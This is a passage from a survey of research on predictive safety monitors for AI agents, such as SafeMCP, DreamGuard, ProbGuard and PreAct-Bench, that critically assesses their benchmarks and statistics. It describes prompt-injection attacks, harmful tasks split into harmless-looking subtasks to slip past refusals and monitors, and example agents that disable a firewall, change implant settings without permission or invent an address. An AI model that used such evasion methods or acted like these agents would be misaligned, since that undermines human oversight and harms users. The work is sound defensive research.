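SafePred reacts to actions that the agent has already proposed. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, also change which actions the agent can propose next. Their monitor sits on a server that provides tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. When the agent requests a tool call, the monitor predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available tool could now cause a disaster. The monitor blocks calls that lead to an unsafe state. Otherwise the call runs, and the monitor removes the tools that it expects to be dangerous from the agent's next menu. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the full set of tools and $\mathcal{A}^{\text{filter}}_{i+1}$ the set that the monitor removes, the agent's next choice comes from

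$$\Phi_{\text{safe}}(s_{i+1}) = \mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{A}^{\text{filter}}_{i+1}$$

In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent with an administrator account turns off the firewall to keep its network access. If the agent has no tool for turning off the firewall, it configures the port it needs instead. It never receives a refusal, so it keeps working. But removing a whole tool also blocks its legitimate uses. Without public links, the agent in the price-list example could not share the slides that way either.

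On ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools and ambiguous instructions, SafeMCP raised the safety score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Wang and colleagues used ToolEmu's tools in their training data, so these scores don't show how well the forecasts would work for tools outside that data.

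JANUS addresses a different problem, which is that a forecast can be accurate and still leave out what matters for safety. Xiong and colleagues trained one model of 8 billion parameters to write forecasts and to judge them. The forecast has to be a neutral account of what the agent will probably do next, without any verdict. The model then reads it together with the prefix, under a warning that the forecast may be wrong, and chooses a label. During training, the model wrote eight forecasts for each prefix and eight verdicts for each forecast. The reward for forecast $S_k$ was

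$$r_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Sim}(S_k, s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_k$$

where $\text{Sim}(S_k, s)$ measures how well the forecast agrees with a summary $s$ of what really happened, and $u_k$ is the average reward of the eight verdicts based on it. A forecast therefore earns reward both for being accurate and for leading to correct verdicts. The second part matters a great deal. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, the average share of attacks that succeeded on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 14.5%, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 68% to 35%.

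The same experiments provide the best evidence here that foresight improves a monitor. A version that never learned to forecast let 14.9% of attacks succeed, about twice as many as the full system, and with it the agent completed only 53% of harmless tasks. When the monitor received a summary of the true future, the attack success rate fell to 5.2%, so better forecasts would help somewhat more. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

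Xiong and colleagues' comparison with other monitors shows a larger difference but is harder to interpret. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on a computer, attacks succeeded in 84.2% of cases without a monitor, 32.3% with the best rival and 7.5% with theirs. The rivals had not trained on their 75,180 examples, which could explain much of the gap. Foresight also had limits when the monitor had little evidence. With only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, their monitor let 49.8% of attacks succeed, while a rival that makes no forecasts let 33.2% succeed.

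SeerGuard adapts the approach to phones. After screening the user's instruction, it predicts the screen that would follow each tap and gives a safe or unsafe label with a short reason. It describes the next screen in words, because generating an image would take much more computation and the screen's appearance rarely matters for safety. Since recordings of harmful phone use are scarce, Yu and colleagues also had a language model write ten safe and ten unsafe interactions for each of 100 popular apps.

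SeerGuard ends the task at the first action it labels unsafe, so one wrong label can stop a harmless task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the published scores imply that completion of high-risk tasks fell from 46% to 16%, while refusals of low-risk tasks rose from none to 26%. The training data may be one reason. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and clicking the checkout button is labeled unsafe because it leads to a payment.

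### Running the agent forward

All these systems ask a model to imagine what the agent will do. A developer who controls the agent can instead run it forward and see. The monitor pauses the agent at a checkpoint, lets $k$ copies continue from exactly the same text, and has a judge read the tool calls $c_i$ that each copy makes. If $J(c_i)$ is the judge's score for continuation $i$, the monitor's score is the mean:

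$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(c_i)$$

If the judge scores four continuations 95, 90, 5 and 90, the final score is their mean, 70. The agent's next move is partly random, and the mean estimates how likely the agent is to go wrong.

Jia and colleagues tested this as part of a study of when agents decide to follow planted instructions. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and reads tool outputs that contain an attacker's instruction. They replayed each run up to the moment when the agent had the planted instruction in front of it, and then reran the rest several times. Let $p(s)$ be the share of reruns from starting point $s$ in which the agent complies, and $\bar y$ the overall share. The part of the outcome that is already fixed at that moment is

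$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar y (1 - \bar y)}$$

If the agent always complies from half of the starting points and never from the other half, $V$ is 1. If it complies 90% of the time from one half and 10% of the time from the other, the variance is 0.16, so $V$ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

For the small model Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 when the agent acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned. When the agent reasoned first, it decided part of the outcome during that reasoning, so no monitor could fully predict the outcome from the context alone. $V$ also varies by model, and was only 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash even without reasoning.

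Jia and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length and sampled four continuations from each cut to find out when the rest of the decision forms. On the banking tasks, the reasoning up to those points had settled 36%, 55% and 62% of what was still undecided when the agent first read the instruction. A monitor can therefore give an early warning, but however good it is, its early verdicts will sometimes be wrong because part of the decision is still open.

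They then compared monitors that read the partial reasoning with one that judged the four continuations. The scores below are for the banking tasks. Each is the probability that the monitor scores a run that ends in compliance higher than a run from the same starting point that does not, so 0.5 is chance. The ceiling is an estimate of the best score any monitor could reach from the same text.

| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
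|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5, judging four continuations | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking, reading the reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, reading the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, reading the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Judging the continuations worked best, even though the judge, unlike the readers, did not know which instruction the attacker had planted. It came close to the ceiling partly because Jia and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the same four continuations. The strong readers also came fairly close, but GPT-4o did no better than chance at the earliest cut. Writing something first can help a weak reader. When DeepSeek-v4-flash, with thinking turned off, had to predict the agent's next tool call before giving its number, its distance from the ceiling fell from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11.

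In some runs the reasoning contained no warning. In one, the attacker wanted the agent to change the account password. By halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, but it had not mentioned a password. All the monitors that read this text gave scores near zero. But the agent changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations, and the judges that saw the continuations rated the password change as almost certain.

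Sampling requires $k$ agent continuations and $k$ judge calls at each checkpoint, and the judge has to recognise a planted action, which GPT-4o often failed to do. If the harmful act may come several steps later, the continuations must also run in a sandbox, a sealed-off imitation of the environment, so that their tool calls do no damage. Outside developers also can't restart many commercial models from the middle of their reasoning.

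The lead time is also shorter than the percentages suggest, because a monitor can't know in advance how long the reasoning will be. On the banking tasks, the strong readers reached 0.81 to 0.82 only after 1,024 tokens, and the median length of the reasoning was 1,432. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.97 and 1.00 when they waited for the agent's actual tool calls. A synchronous monitor could have blocked those calls before they ran, so for attacks like these, looking ahead gives an earlier but less accurate warning.

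## The case for classifiers that learn to anticipate

A look-ahead monitor that runs on a language model makes each forecast from scratch, even after a thousand similar runs. Supporters of a third approach prefer to learn from those runs in advance. Developers can record what followed each kind of situation in past runs and train a classifier to predict how likely each outcome is. In the price-list example, suppose that agents moved an internal file into the workspace folder in 100 recorded runs and later shared it in 40 of them. A classifier trained on those runs would score the move at about 0.4 without simulating anything. Because the score is an average over past runs, its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the present one.

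### Counting what happened next

The simplest version needs no neural network. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, explain it with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their monitor describes the situation with three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. Each possible combination is a state. The developer records runs and counts how often the robot goes from one state to another. In one set of runs, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of about 17%. The software can add one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that the monitor doesn't treat an event as impossible just because no run included it.

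These probabilities are enough to compute the risk several steps ahead. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps of state $i$ is

$$u_h(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, u_{h-1}(j)$$

where $u$ is always 1 for the violated state and $u_0$ is 0 for all the others.

For example, an agent might have three states. It is "safe" until it opens an internal file, "exposed" while it has a copy in the workspace, and "violated" once the file has left the company. At each step, a safe agent becomes exposed with probability 0.1. An exposed agent violates the rule with probability 0.2, deletes the copy and becomes safe again with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays exposed.

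| Steps ahead | Chance of violation from "safe" | From "exposed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 35.6% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 42.0% |

The bottom right figure, for example, is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.392 + 0.3 × 0.079 = 0.420. A developer can compute the whole table before deployment, so the monitor only has to look up the current state. A monitor with a threshold of 25% over five steps would stop every agent that becomes exposed. But 58% of those agents would not have violated the rule within five steps, so most of the alarms would be false even though every probability in the model is correct.

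ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it in seven simulated driving scenarios on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With the threshold at 0.3, it warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before each violation and raised no false alarms. With the threshold at 0.7, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe scenario. In household tasks, an unmonitored GPT-4o-mini agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4%. Stopping it whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6% but also cut completed runs to 10.4%. Warning the agent instead, at the same threshold, worked better overall, with 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% completed.

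The method's main weakness is its assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. An agent that opened the price list to check a figure and one that is about to send it out are both "exposed", and both get 42%. More detailed states would separate them, but somebody has to define those states and collect enough runs to fill in the larger table.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a separate table for each type of task. Its states combine the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 tasks. In 72 test runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, with a false-positive rate of 11.8% and an average of 3.7 steps' warning.

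However, violation rates differed so much between the four types of task that the monitor hardly needed to watch the agent. Violations occurred in all 100 research and communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every research and communication or data-handling task, and at no other time, would do about as well as the monitor. It would catch 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%).

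The violation labels are also questionable. The labelling rules count a violation whenever an agent reads sensitive data and then makes an irreversible network call, such as sending an email, regardless of what the email contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of these agents may have removed the sensitive details first.

### Learning the state

TRACES and DreamGuard are stateful classifiers that learn the state from data. Both use a recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. After each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input, so the list is a running summary of the trajectory.

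*TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) takes its input from the activations of a separate language model that reads the agent's transcript. The monitor compares each step's activations with eight patterns learned from earlier trajectories, and a recurrent network tracks how the matches change. One pattern tends to appear when a tool returns irrelevant web pages and the agent carries on regardless. After each step, the monitor estimates the probability that the run will turn out unsafe.

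TRACES learns from labels for whole runs, which are much easier to collect than labels for steps. Training pushes the score towards 0 throughout safe runs. In unsafe runs, it pushes the score towards 1, more strongly near the end, and penalises the network if an early score is not clearly lower than a later one. Because this training partly produces the rising risk curve, the separation between early scores for safe and unsafe runs is better evidence of anticipation. On ATBench, TRACES had a mean AUROC of 82.2% over four points from 20% to 80% of the way through the run, compared with 62.9% for the best competing method.

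DreamGuard separately estimates the risk that the proposed action is harmful in itself and the risk that the run is heading for harm. At step $t$, a frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen model turns the task instruction $e$, the latest observation $o_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$ into lists of 2,560 numbers. It writes no text and does not reread earlier steps. The hidden state $h_t$, a list of 1,024 numbers, is the only record of those steps.

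The monitor uses $h_t$ and $o_t$ to compute $z_t$, a compact code for the current situation, and then predicts what would follow if the action ran:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(\hat z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})$$

Here $f$ is the recurrent update, and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is a prediction of the next situation, made without the next observation. Two small networks take the predicted state $(h_{t+1}, \hat z_{t+1})$, the action and the instruction as input. One returns the immediate-hazard score $p^{\text{haz}}_t$ and the other the prefix-risk score $p^{\text{pre}}_t$. If the action goes ahead, the monitor computes the next code from the real observation, and the cycle repeats.

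Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict the next observation (as a list of numbers) and to make $\hat z_{t+1}$ agree with the code that it later computes from that observation. This stage needs no safety labels. The second stage trains both scores on labelled steps. The target for the immediate-hazard score is 1 at a hazardous step and 0 elsewhere. The target for the prefix-risk score is also 1 at the first hazard step $t^{\text{haz}}$, and before that it decays with distance:

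$$y^{\text{pre}}_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^{\text{haz}} - t - 1}{\rho}\right) \quad \text{for } 1 \le t^{\text{haz}} - t \le K$$

Lin and colleagues set $K = 3$ and $\rho = 1.5$, so the target is 1 at the step just before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. It is 0 at all earlier steps and throughout safe runs.

In the price-list example, opening the file would have a target of 0.51 and moving it a target of 1. If the agent were only preparing a private summary, the same two steps would have targets of 0. The monitor can't distinguish these runs at that point, so training moves its score towards the average of their targets. The score is therefore higher when such steps have led to leaks more often.

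Distance from the hazard is only a rough guide to when a run went wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which predicts task failure instead of harm, places that point at the first critical error the agent never corrects. It treats prefixes before that error as sound, however close they are to the end of the run.

Single prefix-risk scores are noisy, so DreamGuard also computes a moving average that fades gradually and the mean of the last few scores. It weights these two averages and the immediate-hazard score, and combines the results $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ with a "noisy-or" rule:

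$$S_t = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3)$$

Values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a fused score of 0.66, so several weak signals can combine into a strong one. The monitor blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold, holds it if the fused score reaches another, and otherwise lets it run.

### What DreamGuard detects

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift runs and used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks. The table compares it with the competing method that had the highest F1 on each benchmark. PolicyGuard checks actions against explicit policies.

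| Benchmark | Monitor | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | DreamGuard | 96.4% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| SafetyDrift | TRACES | 87.1% | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | DreamGuard | 74.9% | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDoG 1.5 | 80.0% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | DreamGuard | 82.1% | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | PolicyGuard | 70.4% | 54.4% | 1.9% |
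| ASSE-Security | DreamGuard | 82.9% | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| ASSE-Security | PolicyGuard | 79.1% | 85.1% | 32.5% |

DreamGuard had the highest F1 on three of the four benchmarks, including two that it was not trained on. These results are impressive for a monitor that takes about 25 milliseconds per check. Its worst result was on AgentDojo, where it flagged 29.4% of safe runs. Even Llama Guard 4, a general content classifier, had a higher F1 there (78.3%) and flagged only 6.3% of them. AgentDojo may be hard for this design because the text that signals danger also occurs in safe runs. *Agent Safety From Within* points out that when an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, the run is safe but still contains the instruction.

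Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard live with a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases from ASSE-Security. It raised the share of the 48 unsafe cases that ended safely from 19% to 73%, while the share of harmless cases the agent completed fell from 94% to 90%. The next best monitor, TS-Guard, reached 67% with the same completion rate, so DreamGuard's lead is three cases.

The SafetyDrift result matters most for the claim about foresight, but its test set appears to contain only 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones. All the recall and false-positive percentages on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, and a check of the step labels, described in the appendix, changed 1.9% of the samples, or one in 54. If so, DreamGuard missed one unsafe run and flagged one safe run. With so few runs, the 95% interval for its recall extends from about 82% to 99%, and the interval for its false-positive rate from about 1% to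 18%.

The appendix also reports that both figures varied by 0.2 percentage points over three repeats. A test with 27 runs of each kind can't produce that spread, because a single run changes either figure by 3.7 points.

### Which parts of the design matter

Lin and colleagues removed one part of DreamGuard at a time and tested each version on ASSE-Security. The last column gives the share of unsafe runs in which the first alarm came before the first hazard step.

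| Version | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarm before hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 82.9% | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No recurrent state | 74.7% | 100.0% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| No predicted next state | 76.3% | 76.1% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
| No immediate-hazard score | 52.1% | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No prefix-risk score | 80.9% | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| No averaging over time | 77.8% | 70.1% | 10.9% | 34.2% |
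| No first training stage | 70.3% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| No second training stage | 77.1% | 64.1% | 2.4% | 9.8% |

In the most direct test of the look-ahead step, scoring the current state instead of the predicted one leaves recall almost unchanged but more than doubles the false-positive rate. Predicting the next state therefore seems to help, at least in this test. Removing the immediate-hazard score lowers F1 by 31 points, whereas removing the prefix-risk score lowers it by only two.

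These figures depend on thresholds set on SafetyDrift. A version that flags 92% of safe runs may have useful scores but a badly placed threshold, and a measure such as AUROC would show whether the scores are useful. ASSE-Security consists mainly of immediate hazards, so the same experiment on long runs with delayed harm would better test whether DreamGuard's design helps it anticipate harm.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that the benefit of memory varies. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent monitor to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The monitor ranked risky prefixes better than a similar network without memory on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. The area under the precision–recall curve differed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

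### Foresight or over-warning

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's first alarm came before the hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. The next best methods, TRACES and GuardAgent, each gave an early alarm in 87.1%. The first percentage is consistent with 26 of 27 runs and the second with 27 of 31, so the timing comparison may mix two test sets.

This measure counts any alarm before the hazard as a success, no matter how early. A monitor that stopped every run at the first step would score close to 100%. DreamGuard also had a low false-positive rate on SafetyDrift, so it was distinguishing unsafe runs from safe ones rather than stopping every run.

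But DreamGuard may have raised its early alarms largely by recognising the task. Its average lead was 3.63 steps, so some alarms came at least four steps before the hazard. The training target for prefix risk was 0 at that distance, so those alarms were too early even by the monitor's own training standard. DreamGuard receives the task instruction from the start, and in this dataset the type of task nearly determines the outcome. Lin and colleagues kept training and test runs separate, but agents ran each SafetyDrift task between five and ten times, so other runs of the same task could have been in the training data. A monitor that had learned which tasks end in violations could raise early alarms with few mistakes. That knowledge is useful, but a company could use it to require approval for those tasks, without monitoring each step. To show foresight, a monitor would have to distinguish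 harmful from harmless runs of the same task.

Lin and colleagues' own example of accumulating risk does not show it either. An agent replacing a vulnerable software package reads a vulnerability report, searches the code, and finally sends a request to the public index of Python packages. That request counts as the hazard. In the three steps before it, the prefix-risk targets would be 0.26, 0.51 and 1, but DreamGuard's fused scores were 0.049, 0.005 and 0.007. The score jumped to 0.921 at the request itself. The monitor stopped the request in time, but by judging that action, as an ordinary prefix monitor would. It is also doubtful that looking up a package in a public index is harmful.

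In other experiments, earlier alarms often came with more false ones. The two versions of DreamGuard that warned before the hazard most often, in 62% and 63% of unsafe runs, also flagged 74% and 92% of safe runs. Li and colleagues found the same when they trained a version of TRACES to treat every step of an unsafe run as unsafe. It flagged 87% of unsafe runs before the last step, up from 41%, but the precision of its early alarms fell from 76% to 57%. About half of all ATBench runs are unsafe, so random alarms would have a precision of about 50%.

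An alarm can also come before the agent has done anything. In one case from *Agent Safety From Within*, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without permission. The probe's score is above its threshold from the patient's request onwards, though the request would have been the same if the agent had gone on to ask for approval.

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that penalises alarms for coming too early as well as too late. In each of 1,139 synthetic trajectories, they mark the turn with the first observable sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. An alarm is well timed if it comes at or after the first marked turn and before the second. They tested 16 general-purpose language models, which read the growing transcript and decided at each turn whether to interrupt.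 On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted within the window and named the right type of risk in 40.7%. These models had no special training in anticipation, so the result is little evidence of how well DreamGuard would do. But the same measure would show how many of DreamGuard's early alarms came after an observable sign of risk had appeared.

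A developer can also choose how far ahead the monitor predicts. Huang and colleagues trained versions of PrefixGuard to predict failure within different numbers of steps. Versions with longer horizons always warned earlier, but they did not always catch more failures. On the SkillsBench benchmark, recall fell with each longer finite horizon, probably because the monitor had to learn from many steps that were far from the failure and gave little sign of it.

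## Catching harmful plans made of harmless-looking steps

DreamGuard's early alarms on SafetyDrift did not show whether a monitor can tell harmful from harmless runs of the same task. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses written plans to test whether a monitor can recognise a harmful plan before any single step is harmful. Models that reasoned at length did worse on this benchmark, although advocates of reasoning monitors would expect written analysis to help because the evidence lies in how the steps fit together.

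### Plans cut off before the harm

The benchmark contains 1,000 paired trajectories of 5 to 10 steps, covering academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each task, GPT-5-mini wrote an honest plan and a harmful one with a hidden aim. The harmful plan's early steps had to look ethical on their own while preparing for an openly unethical ending. The monitor receives the harmful plan only up to the first overt violation.

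In one example, a professor with more than 300 students wants consistent grading. The first six steps set up a detailed rubric, practice sessions for the teaching assistants, random checks, and a final review in which the professor can change any grade before release. Plenty of honest professors would take these steps, but the two withheld steps use the review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models recognised where the first six steps were leading.

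The main measure is F1 on the visible steps, averaged over the five subjects.

| Monitor | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Flagging every plan | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard models, three sizes | 0.175 to 0.261 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but it had written the plans.

Half of the plans are harmful, so a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. The smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models scored almost exactly this. A monitor with a lower F1 can still be more useful. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.455, but it was usually right when it flagged a plan. Its threshold was too strict for a test in which half the cases are harmful.

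F1 is also misleading at the top of the table. The paper reports each monitor's miss rate and the precision it would have if 8% of plans were harmful, which is 35% for Gemma3-27B and 100% for GPT-5.4. These figures imply that Gemma3-27B flagged 86% of the harmful plans and 14% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.4 flagged 69% of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones. A company would probably prefer GPT-5.4, although its F1 is lower. GPT-5.4's result is the best evidence here that a monitor can recognise many harmful plans early without constant false alarms.

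It is doubtful how far this carries over to agents, because the plans are written in prose and their wording can reveal the harmful intent. The researchers removed telltale phrases such as "framed as" and "under the guise of". But the published grading example still describes the final review as "framed as quality assurance" and asks the assistants for suggestions "to increase apparent transparency". An honest plan would be unlikely to use such wording, and an agent's tool calls contain no such commentary. Models also scored lower on plans whose individual steps looked more innocent, which suggests that they relied partly on clues within steps.

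Most models needed to see nearly all the steps leading up to the harm to catch a harmful plan. When Gemma3-27B saw only the first 40% of the visible steps, often just two or three, its average F1 fell from 0.839 to 0.258. GPT-4o's rose from 0.613 to 0.789, and the paper does not explain why.

The human score is less reliable than it looks. The annotators judged a sample of 40 cases per subject, and the researchers dropped anyone whose F1 was below 0.3, which raises the average. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.464 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reported human scores for complete plans, in which the wrongdoing is explicit, range from 0.762 to 0.863 depending on the subject, which is lower than for truncated plans. People therefore did better with less evidence, unless the researchers computed the two sets of scores differently.

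### What happened when the models reasoned

The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With thinking on, average F1 fell by 0.082 for the smallest model, 0.017 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.100 for the 8-billion one and 0.208 for the 30-billion one. The drop for the smallest model is not very informative, because without thinking it flagged almost everything.

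The recall and false-positive rates below, for the two largest models, are averages calculated from the published results for each subject.

| Monitor | Average F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 68% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.627 | 51% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 73% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.588 | 48% | 0.6% |

In the paper's summary, the thinking 8B model has a recall of 55.5%, but that figure is for politics alone. The published miss rates for daily life are inconsistent with the F1 scores, though excluding that subject hardly changes the comparison.

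With thinking, the 8B model missed more harmful plans but raised about a tenth as many false alarms. If 8% of plans were harmful, its precision would rise from about 44% to 85%. Perhaps the same model without thinking would have done as well or better at a higher threshold, but *PreAct-Bench* does not report recall at matched false-positive rates, so there is no way to tell.

A stricter threshold is a much less likely explanation for the 30B result, because recall fell by 25 points while the false-positive rate barely changed and precision did not improve. However, the two 30B versions were trained separately, so something else in their training could be responsible. The published monitor prompt also asks the model to write down its thoughts before scoring, so the comparison is between a short analysis and a long one. It provides little evidence about a monitor like Gleipnir, which matched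 a strong reasoning monitor on average without writing anything.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read some of the reasoning behind missed plans and defined four kinds of error:

- The model trusts a step because it follows a formal procedure.
- It judges each step separately and overlooks the pattern.
- It refuses to suspect harm without proof.
- It accepts an innocent purpose that explains a suspicious detail away.

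GPT-5-mini then sorted the missed cases, and the first two kinds made up most of them. In one case, a peer reviewer invites a junior colleague to help with a review but plans to "retain final control and authorship". The monitor's analysis identified this as problematic, then dismissed the concern because the editor had approved the arrangement. Such cases show how a monitor's analysis can lead it to dismiss a correct concern. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not sort the cases missed by non-thinking models in the same way. Those models may have judged steps one at a time just as often.

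Reasoning did bring the models closer to people's judgements of degree. Annotators had rated each truncated plan from 0 (completely ethical) to 5 (completely unethical). For a comparable rating, the researchers had each model predict the next step ten times and counted how many of the predictions were malicious. They compared the two with the ranked probability score:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \left(F_m(k) - F_h(k)\right)^2$$

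Here $K = 6$ is the number of possible ratings, and $F_m(k)$ and $F_h(k)$ are the shares of the model's and the people's ratings that are $k$ or lower. The score is 0 when the ratings match perfectly. If people rate a plan 3 and the model rates it 5, the shares differ by 1 at $k = 3$ and $k = 4$, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4.

Thinking improved the score from 0.679 to 0.357 for the 8B model and from 0.425 to 0.251 for the 30B model. But when the researchers simply asked for a rating, the two 30B versions scored about the same, at 0.179 and 0.181. The written instructions also asked annotators how unethical a plan was, rather than how likely it was to end badly, so a model could match their ratings perfectly and still give wrong probabilities.

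### Reasoning at a fixed false-positive rate

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports the matched comparison on a simpler problem, classifying single texts. Some were prompts and replies that might be unsafe, and others were answers that might contradict their source documents. Each model judged the same texts with and without reasoning, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each mode flagged at most 1% of the harmless texts.

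Reasoning usually raised accuracy but usually lowered recall at the 1% limit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

The cause seems to be how reasoning changes the scores. As with Gleipnir, the score comes from the probability of the verdict word. A reasoning model has usually reached a conclusion before it writes that word, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the conclusion is wrong. In one example, the model first gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. Suppose 30 of 1,000 harmless texts score 0.99. To flag no more than ten of the 1,000, the monitor needs a threshold above 0.99, so it also misses every harmful text that scored 0.99.

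Reasoning did help in some cases. On a set of questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, because its reasoning led to very few false alarms. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and on the other sets of answers the average did about as well as the better mode. Reasoning also helped slightly when QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number, as many monitors of agents do, raising recall at the 1% limit in the safety tests from 10.0% to 15.5%. But reading the score from the verdict's probability without reasoning gave 30.6%.

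Reasoning can improve a monitor's judgement and still make its scores less useful for setting a strict threshold. It might be more worthwhile on long agent runs, because a leak spread over twenty steps may require reasoning to detect, whereas an unsafe chat message often looks unsafe at first reading.

### Split tasks and longer runs

In *PreAct-Bench*'s test plans, whoever is acting has the hidden aim. A user can also hide an aim from the agent by splitting a harmful task into parts. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 study, did this with 50 tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. GPT-4o refused about half of the harmful tasks when given them whole, but only about 10% when given them as seemingly harmless subtasks, and it still completed most of the work.

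The best general-purpose model judged whether a sequence of subtasks had a malicious purpose with 86% accuracy. Monitors did clearly better when they could read the original harmful instruction, and much worse when unrelated harmless subtasks were added. More capable models were not reliably better monitors, and neither better prompts nor combining several monitors reliably helped. Without false-positive rates, it is hard to tell how useful a monitor with 86% accuracy would be in practice. If it misjudged 14% of malicious sequences and 14% of harmless ones, and 1% of all sequences were malicious, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

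Results are similar on DecomposedHarm, another benchmark of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking actions. *PreAct-Bench* reports F1 scores of 0.844 for GPT-5.4 and 0.864 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B on it.

All these cases are short. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on 596 complete agent runs that average 24 steps. The danger comes from the agent's own failures, such as skipping a confirmation before a payment, rather than from an attacker. In one run, the agent looks up a hotel's address, receives an error, and gives the user an address anyway.

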